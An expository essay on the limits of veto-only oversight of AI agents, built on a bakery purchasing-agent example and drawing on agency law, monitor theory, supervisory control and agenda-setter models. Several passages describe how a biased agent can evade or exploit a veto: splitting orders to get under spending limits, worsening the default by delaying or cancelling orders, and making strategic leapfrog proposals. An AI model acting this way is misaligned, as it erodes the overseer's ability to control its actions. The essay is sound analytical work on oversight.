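# How far a human with only veto power can steer an AI agent

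## What a veto is, and how it differs from an instruction and a mandate

An AI agent is a software system that plans and carries out tasks for a person with little human involvement. It may search websites, compare offers, place orders and pay for them. Users usually keep some control over the agent. They can tell it what to do or set limits before it starts. They can also keep a veto, which is the power to stop a decision without putting another in its place. Kings, presidents and upper chambers of parliament have held vetoes for centuries, and some builders of AI agents have given users one too. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that AutoGPT, an early agent, needed its user's consent before certain actions.

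A veto is clearly useful for stopping the current decision. Steering an agent means changing which decisions it proposes or takes later, and it is much less obvious that a person can do that with a veto alone.

A bakery, for example, might use an AI purchasing agent. The software supplier set the agent up to keep the bakery in stock, and the agent works out what to buy, how much, when and from whom. The owner cannot send it messages or change its settings. Each order the agent puts together appears on her phone, where she can approve or refuse it. She can also cancel an order for a day after approving it. She is the overseer, the human who delegates the work and judges the agent's decisions (economists and lawyers say "principal").

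The bakery owner's position is only slightly closer to a pure veto than that of real shoppers who buy through an AI agent. Payment systems are designed for a human clicking "buy", and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard that addresses this problem. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes one arrangement in which the agent assembles a cart with the merchant, selects a means of payment and then asks the user to approve the result. That user, unlike the bakery owner, has at least started the shopping trip.

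### Why delegation raises the question

A bakery owner who had to compare every mill's prices herself would gain little from the software. Delegation is useful because the agent can find out or do things that the overseer cannot, or has no time for, but this also makes the agent's work hard to judge. The owner sees the price of the flour on her phone, but not the cheaper offers that the agent passed over. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. Kolt applies it to AI agents and stresses that the gap in knowledge exists both before the overseer picks an agent and after the agent has acted.

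The gap would matter little if the agent always picked what she would have picked. The agent's bias is the distance between the decision it prefers and the one the overseer would prefer with the same knowledge. A human buyer's bias usually comes from self-interest, such as a commission from one of the mills. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But an AI agent's bias can also come from a goal that leaves out something people care about, or from the commercial aims of the company that built the system. So saying that an AI agent "prefers" a decision may mean only that its training and set-up lead it to that decision.

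The knowledge gap therefore exists with software agents as well as human ones, but the usual remedies work less well on software. Employers discipline human agents with pay, dismissal and lawsuits. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, write that software, unlike people, has no concern for financial or criminal penalties. If that is right, people who use AI agents have to rely more on direct controls such as instructions, limits and vetoes.

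The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's statement of the common law of agency, defines an agent as someone who acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A comment that Desai and Riedl cite adds that the right of control presupposes a principal who can assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. The bakery owner can assess orders to some extent, but she cannot give instructions. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's Reporter, treats instructions as central to control in a passage that Kolt quotes. By that standard, an overseer with only a veto hardly controls her agent.

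But instructions have gaps too. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get a document to a distant office by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by a $150 courier when others would have charged $100 or $75. The instruction didn't specify a courier, and the legal test is only whether the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss's words covered the choice. Every instruction leaves some decisions like this one to the agent, so an overseer who can instruct may still want a veto.

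### Sorting the overseer's powers

In *Spirit of Laws*, his eighteenth-century treatise on government, Montesquieu distinguished the power of resolving from the power of rejecting. The power of resolving is the right to order something on one's own authority or to amend what others have ordered. The power of rejecting, which the tribunes of Rome had, is the right to annul someone else's resolution. He added that a person who may reject may also approve, but that approval only means declaring that he will not reject.

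So the "approve" button on the owner's phone gives her no power that the "refuse" button doesn't already give her. But it matters which one she has to press, because if she doesn't respond, an order that needs her approval won't go out, while one that goes out unless she refuses will.

Montesquieu distinguished the power to remove an option from the power to choose one. An overseer's powers can be sorted by this distinction and by whether they are used before or after the agent decides.

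| | Removes an option | Chooses an option |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent decides | Limit: no order above $500 | Instruction: order 50 kg of rye flour from the nearest mill |
| After the agent decides | Veto: refuse the order. Annulment: cancel it | Amendment: change the order to 50 kg and send it |

An instruction tells the agent what to do, in one case or in a class of cases. A mandate consists of the goals and limits that someone sets for the agent before it starts work. It belongs in both cells of the top row, because a limit removes options, while a goal such as "keep costs down" ranks the remaining options and so roughly chooses among them. An overseer can send an instruction at any time, in response to what has just happened, whereas whoever writes a mandate has to foresee what will come up and seldom foresees all of it. A ban that the overseer sends partway through the work, such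 as "nothing more from that mill", is an instruction that acts as a limit.

The payments industry uses "mandate" more loosely. AP2 has an "Intent Mandate", which records the conditions under which an agent may buy while the user is away, and a "Cart Mandate", which records the user's final authorization of a particular cart. Only the Intent Mandate sets conditions in advance. The Cart Mandate is an approval, which on Montesquieu's account is a decision not to use a veto.

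Annulment is a veto that comes after the decision has taken effect, and it works only as far as the effects can be undone. The owner can cancel an order of flour that has not left the mill, but not after she has sold the bread made from it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot step in before it has finished, they had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into it. People then have to rely on the mandate, because they can neither veto the action in time nor annul it afterward.

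The value of a refusal also depends on the default, which is what happens if the overseer vetoes the agent's proposal. In the bakery, the default is that no order goes out and the shelves slowly empty. But the supplier could have built the software so that a refusal repeats last week's order, and then an owner who liked that order could get it again by refusing. A veto always selects the default, but it isn't an instruction because the overseer usually has no say over what the default is. She also can't always accept the default. Montesquieu thought that powers able to check one another would naturally come to rest, except that human affairs have to move and so force them to move together. Similarly, the bakery owner will approve some order by Friday because she needs flour.

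### Filtering, anticipation and learning

Suppose the owner refuses the agent's order for 200 kg of almond flour. At the least, the flour does not arrive. This is filtering, and it doesn't require the agent to change anything, so the agent may send the same order to her phone the next morning. Filtering can still affect what comes next in a limited way, because the storeroom is emptier than it would have been or because the agent moves on to its second choice. But the agent still chooses by the same rule, so she has not steered it.

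The agent may also anticipate a refusal. If it predicts that the owner will turn down any order above $500, it can leave such orders out, and her veto then shapes its proposals without being used. It could also split a $900 order into two of $450. Her veto has steered the agent in both cases, because steering means changing what the agent proposes, but only the first change is one she wanted.

Or the refusals may change the agent itself. Its developers might use them as training data, or the system might record them and check that record before each new order. This is learning, and unlike anticipation, it persists after the veto is removed. If an agent that merely anticipated refusals is told that nobody will check its orders any more, it will order almond flour again, whereas one that has learned will keep leaving it out, at least until something else changes the agent.

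Only anticipation and learning count as steering. The owner sometimes can't tell them apart, because she sees only that the bad orders have stopped. She would see the same thing if the agent happened to want less almond flour this month. Finding out which has happened takes a test like the one above, with the veto removed.

### Where a refusal begins to instruct

People often use a veto in ways that don't fit these definitions neatly. Suppose the phone lets the owner add a comment when she refuses an order. If she writes "Too expensive," she rules out a whole class of orders, much as a limit would. If she writes "Too expensive, get the rye from the nearest mill," she is telling the agent what to do next, and the refusal is only the occasion for saying it. A fair test is whether she could have sent the same words before the agent had proposed anything. If she could, and they name what to buy,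 they are an instruction. A comment like that works only if the agent can read and keep it, and she can't add one if the phone gives her only two buttons.

*A. Gay Jenson Farms Co. v. Cargill, Inc* (1981), a Minnesota Supreme Court case, shows how a lender with a veto can also come to direct a business in other ways. Cargill, a grain company, financed Warren, a grain elevator (a business that buys, stores and resells farmers' grain). Their contract required Cargill's consent before Warren could spend more than $5,000 on capital improvements or repairs, pay a dividend, or buy or sell stock. When Warren collapsed owing 86 farmers $2 million, the farmers sued, claiming that Cargill had been Warren's principal. The court quoted an older Restatement, under which a lender who merely vetoes a debtor's purchases or sales above certain amounts does not become a principal, but one who takes over the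 management and directs which contracts the debtor makes does. The court considered the consent requirements together with Cargill's constant recommendations by telephone, its criticism of salaries and inventory, and its power to cut off the money, and upheld the verdict against Cargill.

The judges were deciding who had to pay the farmers, not whether Cargill steered Warren well. Cargill apparently did not. Warren had falsified its financial statements, and an audit in April 1977 revealed that it was $4 million in debt. Still, the case suggests that a veto becomes direction when it comes with advice that the debtor has reason to follow. Warren could understand advice given by telephone, and it depended on Cargill's money. An AI agent that receives only "approve" or "refuse" gets no advice and has no such dependence.

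A threat can have the same effect as the telephone call. Suppose the owner announces, through some channel she does not have in the pure case, that she will refuse every order except 50 kg of rye from the nearest mill. Although she has promised only vetoes, she has chosen an option before the agent decides, so the announcement is an instruction enforced by the veto. The threat works only if she is really prepared to refuse an order that would have suited her nearly as well, and if the agent prefers the rye to the default. If the agent is set up to be indifferent to empty shelves, her threat gives it no reason to order the rye.

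A stop button halts everything the agent is doing. "Stop" is grammatically a command, but it removes every option at once, including orders the owner has never seen, and the agent doesn't learn which of them she would have accepted. It amounts to an instruction when the halt itself is what she wants. If she presses stop because she is closing the bakery for August, she has in effect told the agent to buy nothing. At other times a stop may be a clumsy tool. Montesquieu thought that execution has natural limits and consists mostly of momentary operations. He therefore considered the tribunes' power faulty, because it could halt the execution of laws as well as their making, and he would have had the legislature examine afterwards how its laws were carried out. An AI agent's work is mostly execution too, but it is far from clear that software which can place a thousand orders in a minute has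 such limits.

Montesquieu also wrote that a person accused of a serious crime should be able to object to so many judges that those who remain may pass for his own choice. If a court has twenty judges on its list, needs five, and lets the accused strike off fifteen, the accused has chosen the five just by refusing the others. So a long enough series of vetoes can equal an instruction. This works because the list is short, the accused knows who is on it, and the court cannot add names.

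The bakery meets none of those conditions. Suppose there are 1,000 possible orders, the owner wants exactly one of them, and the agent proposes them one at a time in random order without repeating any. She will refuse about 500 on average before the agent proposes the right one, whereas she could have named it in a single instruction. If the agent instead asked each time whether the right order was in one half of the remaining list, ten answers would be enough, but only the agent can decide to ask that way. It might also invent new orders as fast as she refuses old ones, or stop proposing any, and then her refusals would never narrow the list to the one she wants. She would probably approve a tolerable order long before the right one came up, and the agent would have chosen that order.

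## What blocking actions can and cannot enforce

Suppose the bakery owner sees every order before it goes out and refuses exactly the ones that break her rules. Suppose also that the agent neither anticipates her refusals nor learns from them. Computer security researchers have a fairly exact answer to what behavior she can guarantee just by refusing orders, because firewalls and operating systems are in much the same position. They can stop a program's next step but can't control which steps it attempts.

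### Safety and liveness

What blocking can enforce depends on whether a rule forbids or requires something. A safety property is a rule that nothing bad ever happens, such as "never spend over $500 in a week". A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "whenever the flour runs out, eventually order more".

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), define both in terms of runs. A run is the sequence of actions that a program takes, and it may go on forever. Write P(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule". Then:

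- P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks the rule has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that starts with σ′.
- P is a liveness property if for every finite run σ there is some run τ that starts with σ and for which P(τ) is true.

A safety violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone. Once the agent has spent $510 in a week, it has broken the spending rule whatever it does next. A liveness property can always still be satisfied. Even if the shelves have been empty for a month, the agent could order flour tomorrow, so the owner can never point to the moment when it broke the rule.

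### What halting can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only halt the program when the next step would break a rule. The monitor has a record of what the program has done, but no information about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances, so it has to judge each run separately. It can't allow a violation even if a later step could make up for it, because the program may stop before taking that step. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these requirements is a safety property, so the monitor can enforce only safety properties.

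The owner can enforce the spending rule by keeping a running total and refusing any order that would take it over $500. If the agent splits a $900 purchase into two orders of $450, she approves one and refuses the other. A $500 limit on each order would have let both through. Schneider's monitors can also track past actions. One of his examples lets a program send messages until it reads a file, then blocks every message after that.

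A veto can't enforce an instruction like "Keep the shelves stocked," however carefully the overseer uses it, because it can't make the agent act. Schneider describes a seller whom a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver that service, but the seller can stop, and then the customer has paid for nothing. Similarly, the bakery owner can refuse almond flour, sugar and paper bags until the agent proposes wheat flour, but if it proposes nothing, nothing appears on her phone for her to refuse.

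The stricter wording "the shelves are never empty" is a safety property, because an empty shelf is a definite bad event. The owner still can't enforce it by veto, because the shelf empties when a customer buys the last loaf, and the owner can't refuse that sale from the phone.

A veto also can't enforce rules that depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the owner wants the agent's choice of mill not to depend on which mill pays the software supplier a commission. She can't check this from a single run, because she would need to know what the agent would have ordered without the commission. Schneider makes this point about information flow, meaning whether someone can infer one value in a program from another. The owner can still block particular orders that a bias would produce, but she can't target the bias directly.

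Schneider's monitor halts the whole program, which makes it more like a stop button than the "refuse" button on the owner's phone. Schneider also considered monitors that can either halt a program or notify it of the bad step and let it try another, and found that they enforce the same rules as monitors that can only halt. Monitors that could only notify would enforce fewer, because some rules leave a program with no acceptable next step. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) describes a version even closer to the bakery, in which the system requests permission before each controllable action and looks for an alternative if it is refused.

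An owner can also satisfy every safety property by refusing every order. An agent that buys nothing never overspends, but it also leaves the owner with no bread to sell. Basin and colleagues therefore require an enforcement mechanism to have both soundness, which means it prevents every run that breaks the rule, and transparency, which means it leaves alone every run that obeys the rule. Refusing every order is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks orders that obey the rule.

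These results are about guarantees, which must hold for every agent. An agent with a mandate to keep the bakery in stock will probably reorder flour most weeks, but it does so because of the mandate, and the owner's veto only prevents bad orders.

### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Ligatti and colleagues studied a more powerful monitor, which they call an edit automaton. It can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions that the program did not attempt. They proved that it can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, as well as some liveness properties.

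A halting monitor can't enforce the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. If it lets the first action through, the program may stop before the audit, and if it blocks the first action, it may have blocked a program that was going to perform the audit later. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back the program's actions while letting it proceed as if they had gone through, then releasing them all when the audit comes.

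In the bakery, holding back orders can make one action a condition of another, but it can't make either of them happen. The rule might be that an agent which orders anything must eventually file a record for the accountant. If the monitor holds each order until the record arrives, no order can reach a mill without one. But if the agent never files a record, no order ever goes out, and the agent still complies with the rule, which requires a record only if an order has gone out.

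The method also needs points at which all the actions so far comply with the rule being enforced. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. With one file, the monitor can hold back the program's actions until the file is closed, then release them. With two or more, the program might always open another file before closing the last, so the monitor could never release the actions.

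A monitor that can insert actions could fill the shelves by placing the flour order itself. But an owner with that power would be choosing an option, so she would no longer be relying on a veto.

### Events that the overseer cannot block

So far the owner could block anything the agent did, but much of what happens in a bakery doesn't need her approval. Engineers who design controls for factories and communication networks face the same problem, because machines break down and messages get lost whether or not anyone permits it. Ramadge and Wonham began a theory for such systems, which they survey in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). They divide events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it can't. The supervisor watches what has happened and decides which controllable events to disable next. The system itself determines which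 of the remaining events takes place, as Reniers and Cai explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024).

According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), the word "supervisor" was chosen to distinguish something that disables events from a "controller", which in engineering usually forces them.

Let L be the set of all runs that can physically happen, including unfinished ones. Let K be the set of runs that the overseer would accept, K̄ the same set together with every beginning of those runs, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

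K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

If an uncontrollable event can follow an acceptable beginning of a run, the result must also be an acceptable beginning. It has been proved that a supervisor can confine a system to exactly the runs in K̄, the set of acceptable beginnings, when this condition holds, and that no supervisor can otherwise.

To see how the test works, suppose the bakery's storeroom has space for one pallet of flour and already holds one. Three events can happen, each at most once. The agent can order a new pallet, the bakers can use up the old one, and the mill can deliver the new one at any time after the order. The owner can refuse the order from her phone, but she can't control the baking or the delivery. She never wants two pallets in the room.

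The three complete runs are order, bake, deliver; bake, order, deliver; and order, deliver, bake. She accepts the first two but not the third, which puts two pallets in the room. Whether she can enforce this depends on what could happen next without her permission after each beginning of an acceptable run.

| So far | Uncontrollable event that could follow | Still acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bake | Yes |
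| Order | Bake | Yes |
| Order | Deliver | No, two pallets |
| Bake | None | Nothing to check |
| Order, bake | Deliver | Yes |
| Bake, order | Deliver | Yes |

A single "no" fails the test. After the order, the mill may deliver before the bakers have used the old pallet, and the owner can't stop the truck. She has to step in at the last event she can block, so she refuses the order until the old pallet is gone. The only sequence left is bake, order, deliver, which passes every check.

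By blocking early, the owner also gives up the acceptable run in which the agent orders first and the bakers clear the room in time. Ramadge and Wonham showed that K always has a largest controllable part, which a supervisor can enforce by blocking no more than it has to. They illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where a supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. To keep the animals from ever meeting, it shuts the mouse in its room as soon as the cat leaves its own, well before they are close to each other.

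The supervisor in the maze must also ensure that both animals can always get back to where they started. It does this by never closing off the way back, but neither animal has to take it. Similarly, blocking can keep it possible to restock the bakery's shelves, but it can't make the agent restock them. For instance, the owner can refuse a sugar order so large that no money would be left for flour.

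### Why a deadline does not help

An owner who can't enforce "order flour eventually" also can't enforce "reorder by Friday", even though the deadline makes the rule a safety property in form. If Friday midnight passes without an order, the agent has broken the rule and can't repair it.

Basin and colleagues explain why with a rule that a system must answer every request within three units of time. They treat each tick of the clock as an event that a monitor can observe but not prevent. If three ticks pass after a request without an answer, the system has not yet broken the rule, so the monitor has no ground for stopping it. The next tick breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. By contrast, a monitor can enforce their rule that nobody may log in for three units of time after a failure, because a login is what would break it, and the monitor can block logins.

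In the storeroom example, the owner dealt with the uncontrollable delivery by blocking an earlier event, but with a deadline there is no earlier event to block. Reaching Friday without an order leads to a violation at midnight, so she would have to rule that out. She would then have to rule out reaching Thursday without an order, and so on back to Monday morning, before the agent has done anything. The largest controllable part of her rule is therefore empty.

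Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce such a limit if it counted the program's steps instead of seconds. The owner could require the agent to include flour in its next ten orders, and refuse the tenth if none of the first nine included flour and the tenth doesn't either. But the agent can obey that rule forever by ordering nothing.

To meet a real deadline, someone has to be able to make the order happen. Golaszewski and Ramadge added forced events to the original theory in *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events* (1987). Reniers and Cai let a supervisor force certain events that can preempt uncontrollable ones. In the bakery, this would be a button that sends the flour order on Thursday, before the deadline passes. Wonham and colleagues note that engineers can model forcing within the older theory, but the owner would still need that button on their phone.

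### What annulment adds

Now suppose orders go out immediately and the owner has 24 hours to cancel each one. The agent orders 200 kg of almond flour from one mill and reveals a confidential price in an email to another. The owner finds out about both that evening. She cancels the order before the flour ships, but she cannot undo the disclosure, because the other mill has already read the email.

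Ligatti and colleagues use email as an example of the limits of edit automata. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait to see whether the program misuses the reply, and then decide not to send it, because no reply comes unless the email is really sent. Holding an action back works only while nothing outside the monitor's control has to respond to it. Similarly, a one-day cancellation period keeps an order provisional only if the mill also treats it as provisional. If the mill has already turned away another customer to fill the order, cancelling does not bring that customer back.

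Even a reversible action can be hard to undo once others depend on it. Basin and colleagues describe a rule under which every action has an "undo", and after a failure the agent must undo its actions in reverse order before continuing. An agent that had ordered flour and then hired a van would have to cancel the van first, then the flour. A monitor can block anything else the agent tries before it finishes, but it relies on the agent to do the undoing. A monitor that can't prevent failures can't enforce the rule, because a second failure may interrupt the undoing.

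The owner also has to notice in time. If she checks her orders every 12 hours and needs two hours to decide, she will act on each order within 14 hours, before the 24-hour cancellation period ends. If she checks every two days, the agent can place an order just after she checks, and the period will end before she sees it. A longer cancellation period would help with flour orders but not with the email, which can't be undone once it is sent.

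Annulment also changes what she can enforce. If her rule is "never place an order above $500", cancelling a $900 order doesn't restore compliance, because a later action can't repair a safety violation. If she is quick enough, she can enforce the weaker rule that no order above $500 is still standing when its cancellation period ends. For flour, that is probably all she cares about. For actions with immediate effects, the weaker rule may be of very little use, and she needs a veto before the action. Cancelling orders is no better than refusing them at filling the shelves, since it only removes orders.

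### Does blocking every alternative amount to a command?

The veto is arguably more powerful than described so far, because an owner who refuses everything except 50 kg of rye has in effect ordered the rye.

Blocking can work as well as a command when it leaves an agent that must act with only one option. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) applies a supervisor of Ramadge and Wonham's kind to a software agent that learns by trial and reward. In one example, the agent moves around a grid of 16 squares and has four actions at each square. The supervisor forbids two moves to the right in a row, so whether it blocks a move to the right depends on the agent's previous move. If a supervisor blocked three of the four actions instead, an agent that had to move would take the fourth.

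The bakery owner's veto can't make the agent place an order. If she refuses everything except rye, the agent can still order nothing, and she can't veto that. If the supplier had built the software so that one of three standing orders must go out every Thursday, she could get the one she wanted by refusing the other two. But the supplier's design would ensure that an order went out, and her refusals would only determine which one.

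The options also have to be few and known, as they were for the accused in Montesquieu, who in effect chose his judges by striking names off a list. A perfect filter could refuse a million wrong orders, but an agent that never adapts might keep proposing other wrong ones and never order the rye the human wants, even if it is required to keep trying.

With software, knowing the options may be the harder condition to meet. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that a rule against sending has to cover them all. The designer of a robot on a grid can list its four moves. But an AI agent that can browse the web, write code and send email may have many ways to buy flour, and its owner can refuse only the orders that reach her phone.

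## How the expectation of a veto changes what the agent proposes

An agent that anticipates refusals may change its proposals before its overseer has vetoed anything. Political scientists and economists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in governments, where one body writes a proposal and another can only accept or reject it. How far a biased agent shifts its proposals toward what its overseer wants depends mainly on the default, meaning what happens if a proposal is vetoed.

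### The agenda-setter model

The standard model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), which is about local votes on public spending. A school superintendent who wants a large budget proposes a figure, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget falls back to an amount fixed by law. Romer and Rosenthal call the superintendent an agenda setter because he alone decides what people vote on.

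The same thing can happen in the bakery. Let 0 stand for the amount of flour the owner wants left at the end of the week, with each extra sack counting as +1 and each missing sack as −1. She dislikes a surplus and a shortage of the same size equally. The agent wants to avoid running out, so it would like to leave her with ten sacks too many, and its bias is 10. If she refuses its order, she will end the week six sacks short, so the default is −6.

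The owner compares the order only with the default. Any result between −6 and 6 is at least as good for her as being six sacks short, and the agent likes 6 best of these. It therefore orders enough to leave her with six sacks too many. She approves, since refusing would be just as bad. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that people approve when they are indifferent. A slightly smaller order would break the tie.)

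Without a veto, she would have ended up with ten sacks too many. The veto has moved the order four sacks toward what she wants, although she never pressed "refuse". But the size of the effect changes with the default:

| Stock if she refuses | Stock after the agent's proposal | Her distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 10 | 10 |
| −6 | 6 | 6 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | No change possible | 0 |
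| 3 | No change possible | 3 |

If the default is −2, the agent can get no more than 2. If the default is 0, the human gets what she wants by refusing, so the agent can't change the outcome. If the default is 3, she would like less flour, but the agent won't propose less and she won't approve more, so the outcome stays at 3.

With a default of −6 or −2, the owner ends up as far from her ideal as if she had refused. She does better than the default only at −12, where she prefers even the agent's favorite order to an empty storeroom, but her veto has no effect there because the agent would have proposed 10 anyway. So whenever her veto changes the result, she is no better off than under the default, and how well the veto protects her from the agent's bias depends on how good the default is for her.

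Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the choice of new bridge would not depend on the old one's condition. In their example with three voters, if the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve a sum that all three would like to cut, but none of them can propose the cut.

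School budget votes in Oregon provide some evidence for this. A district needed its voters' approval to spend more than a legal base amount, and in many districts this default was zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" raised the default to at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

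A stronger veto can even make the overseer worse off. Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may do better if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. If the bakery's agent could order four sacks without approval, a refusal would leave the owner two sacks short instead of six, so the agent could get her to accept at most two sacks too many. Giving up part of her veto would get her a better result, though somebody would have to set up that arrangement in advance.

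### Does the model fit an AI agent?

Rosenthal (1990) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. For an AI agent, five premises matter most: the agent cares whether the overseer approves, it can predict her decisions, nobody else can make proposals, it proposes only once, and it can't change the default. The model also requires the agent to submit its orders to her.

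An AI agent "cares" about approval if a refusal gets in the way of its goal. An agent whose goal is a full storeroom meets this condition, because a refused order brings no flour. But developers could also train an agent to write plausible orders and count the task as complete once an order reaches the owner's phone. A refusal would not get in the way of that goal, so expecting one would give the agent no reason to change its orders. School superintendents presumably want their budgets to pass, but somebody has to check whether a refusal would get in the way of a particular AI agent's goal.

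Romer and Rosenthal also assume that the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept, so in their model the setter never makes a proposal that would fail, and nobody vetoes anything. An AI agent might estimate the owner's limit from her past approvals and from what it knows about bakeries in general. It will sometimes guess wrong, and then she will refuse. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of a veto's influence, because an owner who never refuses may be steering the agent well or may be approving whatever it sends.

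If the owner had two agents from different suppliers, competition could bring their proposals down to what she wants. If one proposed an order that left her with six sacks too many, the other could offer five, and the first might then offer four. This might not work if both agents ran on the same AI model and shared its bias. An owner who could easily order flour herself would also have a better default. But as Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden point out in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2021), an overseer may know just what she wants and still lack the time or expertise to find it, much as a customer can't buy a product that the salesperson says is out of stock.

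The default may be the hardest premise of Romer and Rosenthal's model to apply to a software agent. In the model, the law fixes the default and the setter can't change it. When an owner refuses an agent's order, the task may stall, and the consequences get worse with time. The bakery might be two sacks short if she refuses on Tuesday and nothing else happens that day, but six sacks short by Friday. An agent that sends its order on Friday can then get a larger one approved than it could have on Tuesday, even if it was just slow and didn't plan the delay. An agent can also make the default worse by acting before it asks, for instance by cancelling the standing order with the old mill before proposing a new one.

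How much a refusal cancels also matters. Suppose an agent arranges the owner's trip to a trade fair, then asks her to approve an overpriced hotel. If refusing the hotel also cancels the train and fair tickets, she will probably approve it. If the agent only has to look for another hotel, she can refuse more freely. Romer and Rosenthal make a similar point about zero-base budgeting, in which government programs have to justify their whole budgets afresh. They suggest that an agency running a program nobody wants to lose may gain from this, because it can threaten people with a budget of zero.

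The assumption that the agent proposes only once is false for most software, which can send another order seconds after a refusal. The assumption that it knows the owner's limit will often be false too. Changing either assumption can change the result a good deal.

### When the agent is unsure what the overseer wants

An agent that doesn't know the owner's limit has to weigh a larger order against a greater risk of refusal. Kartik and colleagues ask what such a proposer would do if it could offer a menu of options, of which the veto holder can pick one or none.

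Suppose the owner gets no flour if she refuses the agent's proposal. The agent wants to order 30 sacks and thinks her ideal order is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 30. Its loss is the square of the gap between 30 and the number of sacks ordered. If it can make only one proposal, the best one is 20 sacks. She refuses if she wants fewer than 10, which happens a third of the time, and the agent's average loss is about 367. If it lets her choose any amount from 0 to 30, she orders her ideal amount and the average loss falls to 300, so the agent does better by letting her choose, even though it would prefer a larger order.

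To see why, suppose the agent removed every amount between 10 and 20 from the menu. An owner who wanted 12 sacks would drop to 10, and one who wanted 18 would go up to 20. If lower amounts are at least as likely as higher ones, the agent would take on more risk with no expected gain in flour. Kartik and colleagues prove that the full range is the best menu under this condition. It is also best if the agent is risk-averse enough.

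The agent may offer fewer options in other cases. If it thinks the owner's ideal is more likely to be high than low, and it cares only about the average shortfall, it may do best to offer only 30 sacks. In intermediate cases, it might let her choose any amount from 12 to 30. Among menus of this kind, the owner gets fewer options the more closely the agent expects her to agree with it, because it then has less reason to expect a refusal. Research on delegation usually finds the opposite: people get more discretion when they agree with whoever delegates to them, because the delegator wants to use their expertise. Here, the agent offers a choice only because the owner can refuse.

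The owner therefore benefits from the agent's ignorance. If it knew that she wanted 12 sacks, it could propose 24, which would be no better for her than having no flour. If it is unsure, it may let her have 12. So a biased agent that learns her tastes from her past orders could serve her worse. An unbiased agent would use the same knowledge to bring her 12 sacks the first time.

A menu also gives the owner more than a veto because she can choose an option, although the agent still writes the list. Her phone would have to show several orders at once. She might instead get part of the same benefit by sending the agent a short message before it proposes anything. Kartik and colleagues discuss a 1989 model by Matthews in which the vetoer can send a nonbinding message that doesn't itself affect her payoff. She can in effect threaten a veto, which gets her a compromise, or signal that she will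 go along, which gets her the proposer's favorite. The result is the same as a menu with those two options. Under the conditions that Kartik and colleagues study, a menu with a range of options is better for both sides.

### When the agent can propose again

An owner who can only approve or refuse can still see more than one option if the agent sends a new proposal after each refusal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer that can keep doing this indefinitely. The default stays in force until the vetoer accepts a proposal, and both sides prefer to agree sooner. The proposer doesn't know which outcome the vetoer likes best and can't commit in advance to its later proposals.

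The owner now has a reason to refuse even orders she prefers to the default, because a better one may follow. The agent might start at 30 sacks and reduce the order after each refusal. If a delay matters little, she won't accept 30 when she expects it to offer 24 a minute later. The agent then has to reduce the order quickly, and the owner gets close to her ideal unless her ideal is extreme. Sellers who can't promise not to cut their prices have the same problem, because their customers wait for the lower price.

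But the agent may have a better strategy, which Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. It makes a low offer first and a high one if that is refused. Suppose the agent wants 30 sacks and knows that the owner wants either 12 or 18, and that each side cares only about how far the amount is from its ideal. The agent first proposes 6 sacks, or slightly fewer to allow for the owner's dislike of waiting. An owner who wants 12 accepts, because she expects the next offer to be 30, which is worse for her than no flour. An owner who wants 18 refuses, because the 30 she expects next is no further from her ideal than 6. The agent concludes from the refusal that she wants 18, proposes 30 and sticks to that offer. She accepts, because 30 sacks are better for her than none.

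If the agent had reduced its offers step by step, it would have got about 24 sacks from either owner. It can expect more from leapfrogging if it thinks the chance that the owner wants 18 is above three in four. At four in five, for example, the average order is about 25 sacks. The owner who wants 12 also gains, since she ends up 6 sacks from her ideal instead of 12. But the owner who wants 18 ends up 12 away instead of 6, because the agent learned from her refusal that it could ask for more.

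In their general model, Ali and colleagues prove that a patient proposer can do almost as well with repeated single offers as with the best menu. This is one equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which neither side can do better by changing only its own part. Under some conditions, step-by-step concession is also an equilibrium, and the proposer can do worse in it than if it had only one chance to propose. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other, or "norms" in Ali and colleagues' terms.

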